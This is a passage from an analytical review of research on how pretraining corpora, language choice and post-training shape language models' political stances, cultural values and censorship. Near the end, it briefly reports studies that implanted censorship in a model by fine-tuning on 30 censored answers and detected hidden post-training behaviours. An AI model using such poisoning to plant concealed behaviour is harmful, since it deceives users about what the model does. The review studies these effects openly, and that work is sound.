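A more serious problem is that the corpora are nearly copies of one another in their politics. The pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. If a model correlates at $r$ with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at $\rho$ with another, then the model's correlation with the other corpus must lie within

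$$r\rho \pm \sqrt{(1 - r^2)(1 - \rho^2)}.$$

For Falcon2, $r$ is 0.88, and with $\rho$ at 0.997 the formula puts its correlation with the Pile between 0.84 and 0.91. Falcon2 must therefore match the Pile, which it wasn't trained on, about as well as it matches RefinedWeb. The result shows that models lean the way English web text leans, but it can't show that a model picks up the peculiarities of its own training corpus. A data-mix mandate depends on that effect, because it tries to make one corpus different from the rest.

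A better test would compare two models trained on different corpora and check whether the first is more favourable than the second on just those issues where its corpus is also more favourable. RefinedWeb and the Pile are unsuitable for this, because their scores never differ by more than 0.06, and noise in the models' answers would hide so small a gap. The test needs corpora that differ substantially, and far more than eight issues. A data ablation, in which researchers train the same model twice and change only part of the text, would be better still. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal" and write that these do not establish "that altering the data would proportionally shift model behavior".

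*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) found the same puzzle in court cases. It used 32 US Supreme Court decisions on which pollsters had surveyed the public, including one on whether states could ban religious gatherings during the pandemic. The team asked eight models each question 30 times. To score five corpora on the same cases, they searched for keywords and the names of the parties, then had Llama 3 70B rate from 1 to 5 how far each document supported the ruling. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with those of human annotators, which is decent but leaves a lot of noise. Searching by keyword finds more text on a narrow dispute than random sampling would, but it misses documents that discuss the issue in other words.

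Two versions of the first Olmo model correlated with Dolma, their actual pretraining corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. But six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma and with two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. The six included Llama 3, for whose training data RedPajama is the nearest public substitute, and GPT-4o, whose training data is secret. Xu and colleagues suggest the reason is that the corpora have similar leanings. One of the two exceptions was BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, which matched none of the three corpora. They suspect this is because of its non-English training text. That would be encouraging for a language quota, but it is a guess about a single model.

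Xu and colleagues appropriately used the Williams test, which corrects for the fact that two correlations involving the same model are not independent. An ordinary comparison of such correlations can mislead. The test showed that GPT-4o and both Olmo models were significantly closer to the three corpora than to the surveyed public. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama and at 0.48 with Democratic voters, but this difference could be chance, so they could not tell which it was closer to. The same test could compare a model's correlation with its own training corpus to its correlation with another corpus, although these corpora are so alike that it would find little difference.

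One audit found no significant link between Olmo's stances and its post-training data. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the fine-tuning data, and only ten had any in the preference data.

### Different filters, same direction

The finding in Ceron and colleagues that matters most for mandates is that all the corpora lean the same way on each of the eight issues, even though different teams built them with different filters. The strength of the stances varied. For instance, RefinedWeb and the Pile, the least curated corpora, differed significantly from both of Olmo 3's corpora on foreign policy and free-market economics. So a rule that makes a developer swap one general English web corpus for another should strengthen or weaken some of the stances in the text but reverse none of them.

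A rule might still reverse them, since the teams were filtering for quality and nobody was trying to change the politics. A deliberate change might need little text. Suppose 5.4 per cent of a corpus is political and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by two to one. Then 3.6 per cent of the documents lean left and 1.8 per cent lean right, and adding right-leaning documents equal to another 1.8 per cent of the corpus would even up the count. But a developer could also replace 30 per cent of the corpus with recipes and football reports from the favoured country and leave the political count almost unchanged.

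A rule about source types could also shift a corpus's politics by accident. The first version of the study looked at the 25 web domains that supplied most political documents to Olmo 2's pretraining corpus. Blogs accounted for 17 per cent of the right-leaning documents and 12 per cent of the left-leaning ones, while prominent news outlets accounted for 7 per cent of the right-leaning documents and 11 per cent of the left-leaning ones. A legislator might well propose a minimum share of professional journalism to improve accuracy, but this would probably also move an American corpus somewhat further left.

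### Audits by country of origin

All three political audits cover English text and mostly American politics. Other researchers have tried to determine which countries the text in a corpus comes from, but they disagree on how to do it.

The oldest method locates the server that hosts a page. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, traced 175,000 pages from C4 and found 51.3 per cent of them on servers in the United States. Servers in India held 3.4 per cent as many pages as the American ones, and servers in Nigeria 0.03 per cent as many, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Elazar and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, did the same for five corpora and again found mostly American servers, followed by servers in other English-speaking countries. Both teams warn that a server's location is a poor guide to the author's. For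 example, a Lagos newspaper that rents space in a Virginia data centre counts as American.

*AboutMe* (2024) instead located websites using their owners' "About" pages. A program picked out the place names on each page, and the country named most often was taken as the site's location. In a hand-checked sample, this was correct for 79 per cent of the sites the program could place. The United States and the United Kingdom were the most common countries here too. This is much more direct evidence about the author, but it is available only for sites with such a page.

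The largest attempt covers FineWeb, an English corpus that Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl, and its multilingual companion FineWeb-2. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a country in the web addresses of all 30.9 billion documents. They could assign a country to 25.6 per cent of the documents, and with high confidence to only 7.7 per cent. Even the high-confidence labels matched the server's country only 22 per cent of the time, and the country declared in the page's code 41 per cent of the time. They illustrate the difficulty with an Egyptian recipe in Arabic, on a .com address, delivered by a French company's servers.

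These numbers would make an origin quota very hard to enforce. Suppose a law requires 30 per cent domestic text, and an auditor can identify 10 per cent of a corpus as domestic. Even if every label is right, the 74 per cent without a label could be all foreign or all domestic, so the true domestic share could be anywhere from 10 to 84 per cent.

Within English, spelling is a rough proxy for where a text comes from. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora and all 21 post-training datasets they checked. On a broader score that also covers grammar and phrasing, American English scored about 72 to 80 per cent in the pretraining corpora. American forms reached 81 per cent in the preference and safety data. But British spelling is also standard in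 India, Nigeria and Australia, so it can't identify a country. A developer could also meet a spelling quota with search-and-replace.

State media are easier to assign to a country, because a list of outlets fixes the country in advance. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched the web addresses of such outlets against FineWeb and FineWeb-2 and found 118 million articles. These made up 0.36 per cent of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025. Of those pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control, as opposed to independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39 to 93 per cent. This is partly because the US broadcaster behind Voice of America was reclassified as controlled in 2025, but under the 2022 classification the share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent. The last jump came when independent publishers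 began to block web crawlers. A developer who fills a news quota with whatever is free to collect will therefore get more government-controlled news than a few years ago.

State media supply a large share of the pages in small languages. In FineWeb-2 they account for 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages, 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian, against 1.0 per cent of the Russian and 0.2 per cent of the Chinese. A quota for Belarusian would bring in a good deal of state news unless it excluded those outlets. The share for Norwegian Nynorsk is about the same as for Belarusian, at 7.7 per cent, but all of it comes from independent public broadcasters. Li and colleagues counted web addresses, so they missed state reports that private newspapers reprinted. Other researchers have found such reprints in the multilingual corpus CulturaX by matching the text itself.

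None of these audits compares the stances of pages from different countries across a whole corpus. They don't show, for example, whether the French pages in FineWeb-2 take different positions on taxes or migration from the American pages in FineWeb. An origin quota meant to change a model's values relies on such a difference.

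## The same model questioned in different languages

Researchers can ask one model the same question in several languages to look for differences in stance between them, without auditing a corpus. The model's weights and post-training stay the same, so if the answers differ consistently, the model must link different answers to different languages, and the training text in each language is an obvious source of those links. If a model supports Greece's position on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish, the Greek and Turkish pages in its corpus may well have supported opposite positions.

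Other things change along with the language, though. The translated question may have a slightly different meaning. The model may refuse to answer in one language but not in another, and its developer may have done most of the post-training in English. The model may also understand one language less well. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 17 models judge whether answers on public issues in 14 languages expressed appropriate values, and found significant gaps in accuracy between the languages. Since rewording alone can change an answer, a study that compares languages needs to show that translating a question changes the answers more than paraphrasing it does.

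Answers that stay the same across languages are ambiguous too, because either pretraining or post-training could be the cause. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, chose Danish and Dutch as test cases because each is used mainly in one country. They reasoned that a model whose values come from pretraining should express Danish values in Danish, while a model whose values come from post-training, which is mostly in English, should express American ones. But a model could also express American values in Danish because most of its pretraining text is English and what it learned from that text carries over to Danish.

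### Early tests with opinion surveys

The first large test found that the language of the questions had little of the expected effect. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys into a dataset, GlobalOpinionQA. They compared the probability that one Anthropic model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. In English, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers closest to those of people who speak those languages.

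Naming a country worked much better, but it produced caricatures. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model put 73.9 per cent of its probability on "morally unacceptable", an answer that about 31 per cent of Russians had chosen. They also varied the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

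A year later, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, did find an effect of language. They took 30 questions from the World Values Survey and had four models answer as 303 Egyptians and 303 Americans with matching age, sex, class, education and marital status. A model got full marks for giving the real person's answer and partial marks for a nearby one. On a question with five ordered options, for example, an answer one step away scored 0.75. The team left out cases where the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer. The average scores, out of 100, were:

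| Model | Egyptians, English prompt | Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Americans, English prompt | Americans, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA-2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

Arabic prompts improved the match with Egyptians by 1.5 to 3.3 points for three models and worsened it for LLaMA-2, whose training text was mostly English. These changes were small compared with the gap between the two countries, as the match with Americans was 12 points better than the match with Egyptians when averaged over models and languages.

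The comparison of LLaMA-2 and AceGPT is better evidence about the data mix, because AceGPT is LLaMA-2 with further training on Arabic and English text. AceGPT matched Egyptians 4.8 points better than LLaMA-2 did when questioned in Arabic, but it matched Americans 9.4 points worse in English. AceGPT's developers also tuned it to follow instructions, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training, which weakens it as evidence for a pretraining quota. mT0-XXL had the most balanced mix of languages and still matched Egyptians no better than GPT-3.5 did. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that the model's limited capacity was split among too many languages.

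Rystrøm and colleagues later tested whether the problem would disappear as models became better at other languages. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, without naming a country, so that the language was the only clue to the culture. They then compared the share of imagined people in favour with real survey results. Among Google's Gemma models, those more skilled in a language matched its speakers' values more closely in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Among OpenAI's models, the relationship outside English was negative or not significant. How consistently a model answered a repeated question predicted the match better than its language skills did, so some apparent progress in cultural alignment may only reflect less noisy answers.

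A model's factual knowledge of a culture can also lag behind its fluency in the language. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions written from local sources in 11 language groups and found that a model could perform well across languages and still have poor knowledge of the local culture.

### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and may do so in a different language from the question. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the two languages separately. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. They presented each dilemma in both English and Chinese and told the models which language to reason in. Nine models completed all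 four combinations of question and reasoning language.

Let $Y(s,t)$ be the percentage of verdicts against the writer when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $t$, with $E$ for English and $C$ for Chinese. The effect of the reasoning language is the average change when only $t$ changes:

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(E,C) - Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) - Y(C,E)|\big).$$

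The same calculation gives the effect of the story's language when $s$ changes instead. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved the percentage by 7.16 points on average, and changing the story's language moved it by 3.46. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.88 and 3.34. The ratio of the two effects stayed at about two when the translations came from Google Translate instead of language models.

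The two-to-one ratio applies to the overall percentage of harsh verdicts, not the number of individual verdicts that changed. For most models, translating the story reversed about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language, and for some it reversed more. The reversals from translation went in both directions and largely cancelled out, as one would expect if small differences in wording caused them. Changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts more consistently in one direction, and verdicts were generally more lenient when both story and reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English.

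Li and colleagues also estimated how much each model's verdicts depended on considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority. The order of importance was nearly the same in every condition, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The models applied similar priorities with different severity, which is a much smaller change than adopting another culture's morality. Some of that change may not be cultural, since the Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long and shorter reasoning tended to accompany lenient verdicts. The instructions also told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which invites role-play. Telling it to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards weakened the effect but did not remove it.

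A model probably learns to reason in a particular language largely during post-training, where developers supply or reward the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when instructed to. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that AI agents translated tasks into English and planned in English before answering, and that fewer than 1 per cent complied when told to reason in the language of the task. A government could therefore fill a training corpus with its own language and still get a model that reasons in English.

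### Debate statements and Chinese social values

Two other studies from 2026 compared models' answers to questions about values in different languages. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) took 281 statements from the debating site Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 in English and Chinese whether they agreed. They used the answers to score each model on six cultural dimensions devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, including acceptance of unequal power and concern for the long term. The difference between English and Chinese was statistically significant in only four of the 24 comparisons (one for each model on each dimension), two for GPT-4.1 and two for DeepSeek-R1. Negru and colleagues suggest that models may express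 "a common profile" regardless of the user's background.

Their evidence for a common profile is weak. The long-term dimension is measured with only 24 statements, so the test could easily miss a real difference. Qwen's average on it rose from 0.18 in English to 0.73 in Chinese, on a scale from −2 to 2, but the change was not significant. Oddly, DeepSeek's much smaller change, from 1.09 to 1.00, was. To show that two profiles are the same, the team would have needed an equivalence test, like the one Jaebeom You's team used on C4. The Chinese versions came from Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked them.

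C-Voices is much larger. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, built this dataset around 12 "Chinese social values", among them patriotism, harmony, the rule of law and friendliness. They had a language model turn topics from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, into dilemmas with two possible actions. One action upholds the value and the other sacrifices it, typically for personal or short-term gain. Reviewers approved 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese, and translation into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish brought the total to 86,400. Of the 14,400 dilemmas, the team kept 2,400 for testing and used the other 12,000 to look for the values inside the models. Four models rated how closely the value-upholding action resembled what they would choose. Their average scores in four of the languages, apparently out of 100, were:

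| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

The two Qwen models, which are Chinese, varied by less than five points, while Mistral varied by almost 28. No model supported Chinese values most strongly when questioned in Chinese, and Mistral's support was by far its weakest in that language. If a prompt in Chinese brought out the values in Chinese text, support should be strongest in Chinese. Mistral was trained mostly on English, so its low score may reflect poor Chinese more than low support for harmony or friendliness. The dilemmas are also a weak test of distinctively Chinese values, since people almost everywhere approve of honesty over personal gain.

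### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the topics, as the clearest language effects concern disputes between countries that speak different languages. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, put seven such questions to seven models in the languages of both sides, including who owns Crimea and which side is right about Kashmir. In 18 of 49 cases (36.7 per cent), the model changed sides when the language changed. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favoured Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish. Alali and colleagues think that the text in each language mostly repeats that side's case. State media may supply some of that text, which is relevant to an audit of 37 countries with different levels of press freedom.

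Responses on other topics hardly changed. Every model answered that the blockade of Qatar was unjustified and that Palestinians are oppressed, whatever the language or the arguments in the prompt. DeepSeek's answers supported the Chinese government on Tibet and the South China Sea under every kind of prompt. This consistency could come from post-training or from training data that favors the same position in every language.

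Topic can't be the whole explanation, because *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) also studied rival countries but found that four models seldom changed position between English, Chinese, Russian and French. Large effects also appear outside politics. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models how much money they would accept on a user's behalf for an inconvenience such as waiting. Switching from English to another language nearly always raised the price, in some cases a hundredfold. The pattern did not clearly follow the cost of living where the language is spoken, so it is hard to read as a cultural value and may only reflect unreliable handling of numbers.

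The evidence on answer format is indirect. *Framing the Narrative* found that a politically loaded premise moved the stances of seven models by 1.02 to 2.21 points in open text and by 0.37 to 1.26 points in multiple choice, though the effect on Qwen 3.6 27B was larger in multiple choice. If language works similarly, multiple-choice surveys will often understate its effect. In C-Voices, Qwen3-8B's ratings differed by 4.7 points between the four languages in the table, but when it had to choose between the two actions, its support for the value differed by only one point. A researcher using only the forced choice would have concluded that language made no difference to this model.

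Differences between models are the best-supported explanation, because they appear even when the questions and format are the same. In the study by Alali and colleagues, changing the language altered Grok-3-mini's stance on one of 18 issues and DeepSeek's on seven. In the moral dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the verdicts of Baidu's Ernie by more than 20 points and those of Claude by less than three.

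Prompting in a user's native language can move models in opposite directions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured whether advice favoured the individual or the group. Native-language prompts moved Claude further towards the group but moved Gemini towards the individual, as Gemini seemed to treat the language as a sign that the user valued autonomy. Stating the user's country had a more dependable effect, shifting all three models in the study towards the group by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that, on a questionnaire about moral foundations, using a nation's language brought a model's answers closer to those of that nation's people more readily if the model came from the same country.

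### English as an internal pivot

Researchers have looked inside models to find out why answers often stay the same across languages. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The model converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) reviews the best-known result. When Llama-2, whose training text was 89 per cent English, translates from French to Chinese, the English word tends to appear in the middle layers before the Chinese one. English seems to act as a pivot between the other languages.

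*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found a similar pattern by directly comparing hidden states for 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. In Llama 3 8B, the hidden states for different languages were separate in the first layers, converged near those for English in the middle and separated again at the end. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also found shared representations followed by language-specific ones, which supports part of this account.

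The evidence that languages share representations is stronger than the evidence that the shared form is English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods to the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens showed a lot of English, but comparing each hidden state with the typical states for each language showed less English and more mixing of languages. The English bias was strong in Llama-2, weaker in Aya-23 and weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Bayazit and colleagues therefore warn against claiming that models have a single internal language.

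Interventions give more direct evidence of sharing between languages. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* removed the English steps from agents' written reasoning and controlled for its length. In the three models that used English heavily, the agents then agreed less across languages. Xu and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's hidden states for the two kinds of action in the Chinese dilemmas. Adding that difference to the hidden states while the model worked in any of the five other languages raised its support for the Chinese values. Political fine-tuning can also carry over between languages.

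Developers have a good reason to increase sharing between languages, because it lets a model use facts learned in English to answer in Korean or Greek. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured a drawback using Gemma 12B and six languages other than English. One training method that increases sharing raised accuracy on general knowledge by 1.9 points but lowered it by 3.4 points on questions whose answers depend on the culture. For example, a model asked in Greek for the emergency number might answer "911". Han and colleagues found that general knowledge was easiest to transfer in the middle layers, while local knowledge was mainly in deeper ones.

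### Why sharing weakens a language quota

A simplified calculation shows what sharing does to a quota. Suppose that Danish pages have a stance score of 0.6 on some policy and all other pages have a score of 0.2. Suppose also that the model's answer in language $\ell$ is a weighted average of the whole corpus and the text in that language:

$$a_\ell = s\,\bar{v} + (1 - s)\,v_\ell,$$

where $v_\ell$ is the stance of the text in that language, $\bar{v}$ is the average stance of the corpus, and $s$ is the degree of sharing, from 0 to 1. If a quota raises the Danish share of the corpus from 1 to 30 per cent, the answers change as follows:

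| Degree of sharing | Answers in Danish | Answers in English |
|---|---|---|
| None ($s = 0$) | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Half ($s = 0.5$) | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.20 → 0.26 |
| Complete ($s = 1$) | 0.20 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.32 |

If the model shares nothing between languages, the quota has no effect on the stance of its Danish answers, because they already follow the Danish pages. If it shares everything, thirty times as much Danish text moves both the Danish and the English answers less than a third of the way to the position of the Danish pages, although a Danish legislator has no particular reason to want the English answers to change.

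The calculation leaves out two things that favour a quota. A model trained on only 1 per cent Danish text may not have learned what Danes write about the policy. More Danish may also reduce the sharing between languages, since the more multilingual models show a weaker English bias. If $s$ fell from 1 to 0.5 while the Danish share rose to 30 per cent, the Danish answers would go from 0.20 to 0.46. AceGPT's extra Arabic may have worked partly in this way, since its match with Egyptians improved most in Arabic. But its match with Americans fell sharply in English, so the new text also affected its English answers.

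## Models built in different countries compared

Researchers can also keep the questions fixed and change the model, for example by asking a Chinese and an American model about the same politician. If the answers differ in line with the two countries' politics, the models' training text is one possible cause.

The main weakness of this design is that developers in different countries differ in several ways at once. A Chinese company has probably trained its model on more Chinese text than an American company has, but it also chose its own post-training examples and must comply with Chinese law. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a comparison between countries therefore can't isolate the effect of regulation. For the same reason, it can't isolate the effect of the data mix.

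### Descriptions of 3,991 political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from eight countries to "tell me about" each of 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, a deliberately ordinary request. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description as if a stranger had written it, and asked it to rate on a five-point scale how positively the writer seemed to view the person. They tested each model in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported, which gave 77 combinations of model and language.

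GPT-4 had labelled each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union, using English Wikipedia. The team averaged the ratings for each of the 61 labels, giving every combination a profile of 61 numbers. They then used principal component analysis to find the axes along which the profiles differed most. One axis, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the conservative end. A second axis, which separated criticism of China from support for a multipolar, free-market world, accounted for 11.3 per cent.

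These percentages describe how the differences align, not how large they are. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*) that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could add up given how widely people use chatbots.

The ratings depended on the developer's region as well as the language. Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups more favorably. The clearest contrast was between American models questioned in English and Chinese models questioned in Chinese. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because this comparison changes both the language and the developer,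 it shows their combined effect.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures more than xAI's Grok did, and Baidu's model leaned more towards China and Russia than Alibaba's Qwen did. Companies in one country work under the same national law and can draw on much the same public web, so these differences probably come from the companies' own choices. Those choices could be about pretraining text as easily as post-training. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they built their models.

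The method also misses political refusals. The team discarded 14.26 per cent of the responses because the description did not match the person's Wikipedia summary or the model declined to describe the person. A model that refuses to discuss a dissident therefore gets no rating for that person.

### Refusals and omissions in Chinese models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured how often four Chinese models and five American ones refused to answer 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually asked in 100 separate conversations per model. The subjects included protests, dissidents and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent.

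When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were generally shorter and sometimes left out the main point. One model's answer about internet regulation in China omitted the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another's misidentified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. But the evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on refusals. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6 to 10 per cent for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range.

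Pan and Xu ran two checks on whether training text could explain the gap. First, they repeated the questions in English. Every model they could test in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but the language made much less difference than the developer's country. They conclude that training data can't be the whole explanation. However, models share much of what they learn between languages, so Chinese text can affect English answers too, which weakens this check.

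Second, they looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss openly. The gap was much smaller there, which is evidence against a general cultural or technical difference. The corpus could still be the cause, since censors delete text about sensitive subjects and leave the rest. The form of the answers is better evidence of the cause. A model that knows little about a subject because of a gap in its corpus tends to guess, whereas a stock apology that "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information" looks like the product of post-training or of a filter around the model.

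Liu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by varying the request rather than the model. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Researchers have found that censorship on Chinese social media likewise targets collective action more than criticism. A generally cautious model would not show that pattern, but the experiment does not show which stage of training produced it.

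Such refusals may not always stem from the laws of the developer's own country. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, tested ten commercial models, nearly all of them American. The models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about freer countries (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material.

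Counting refusals also misses models that answer with a slant. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that slanted answers were far more common than refusals across nine open-weight models. Qwen3.5-9B would have looked almost uncensored by a count of refusals alone, because it did not flatly refuse any of 16 sensitive questions about China, but its answers closely followed the official line.

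The slant can reach questions about other countries. In April 2026 the Central European Institute of Asian Studies asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia saw the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) gives the share of answers on the ten most sensitive topics in which material about China largely displaced the country in question:

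| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Language has a large effect on three of these models, but it had a fairly small effect on refusals in Pan and Xu's study. Chinese law applies to all four developers, so it alone can't explain why Qwen and Kimi differ so much. The figures are rough, because Claude did the scoring and each model answered each question only once in each language. The questions also went through OpenRouter, which passes them to various hosting companies that may add their own instructions.

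### Attempts to remove the censorship by post-training

The best evidence on the role of post-training comes from models that are closely related to one another. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 questions in English that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 censored, after removing any that other companies' models treated as harmful. In 97.3 per cent of cases R1 did not refuse. It skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a standard pro-government statement. The team then put the same questions to related models:

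| Model | Relation to R1 | Censored answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Same base model, different post-training | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models | Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs | 0.15–0.30% |
| R1 1776 | R1 after further post-training by the American company Perplexity | 0% |

The selection of questions exaggerates the differences. It guarantees R1 a score of 100 per cent, so almost any other model would look better. Even so, R1 and V3 share a pretraining corpus, so a gap this wide between them is hard to explain without post-training.

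R1 1776 is the most direct test of whether post-training can remove censorship. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the result as free of the Party's censorship, based on a multilingual test with more than 1,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues also found no censored answers, but they asked questions only in English. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) found the answers largely unchanged in an informal test in Chinese. R1 1776 still described Taiwan as "an inalienable part of China since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang. Post-training therefore seems to have removed the censorship in English but left much of it in Chinese. The remaining censorship could come from Chinese pretraining text or from too few Chinese examples in the retraining, but nobody has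 tested which.

A model can learn to censor a topic from very little data. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 ordinary training examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. Qwen is itself a Chinese model, so the examples may have strengthened censorship it had already learned, and an American model would have been a better test.

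*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained a Qwen base model to reproduce the post-trained version's internal activity on harmless text. The two models then matched on every kind of prompt except those about subjects sensitive in China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap, which suggests that Qwen's post-training caused it. But the study also found an unusual signal on the China-related prompts in a DeepSeek base model, before any post-training, so pretraining may also contribute.

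A model's answers can also depend on which company hosts it, which a study would miss if it named only the model and its country of origin. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 diverged from a mostly Western set of models on 100 questions about China, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. The two versions were nearly indistinguishable on sensitive American subjects. Naseh and colleagues describe R1's censorship as persisting in copies that users run themselves, so Amazon may have changed the settings or added instructions.

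### National models with a published data mix

Refusals about Tiananmen Square are an extreme case. Most governments that consider a quota want a model to reflect ordinary local opinion. The natural place to look for evidence is a national model whose data mix is public, such as Switzerland's Apertus. *Apertus* (2025) reports that about 40 per cent of the model's pretraining text was in languages other than English, far more than in most large models.

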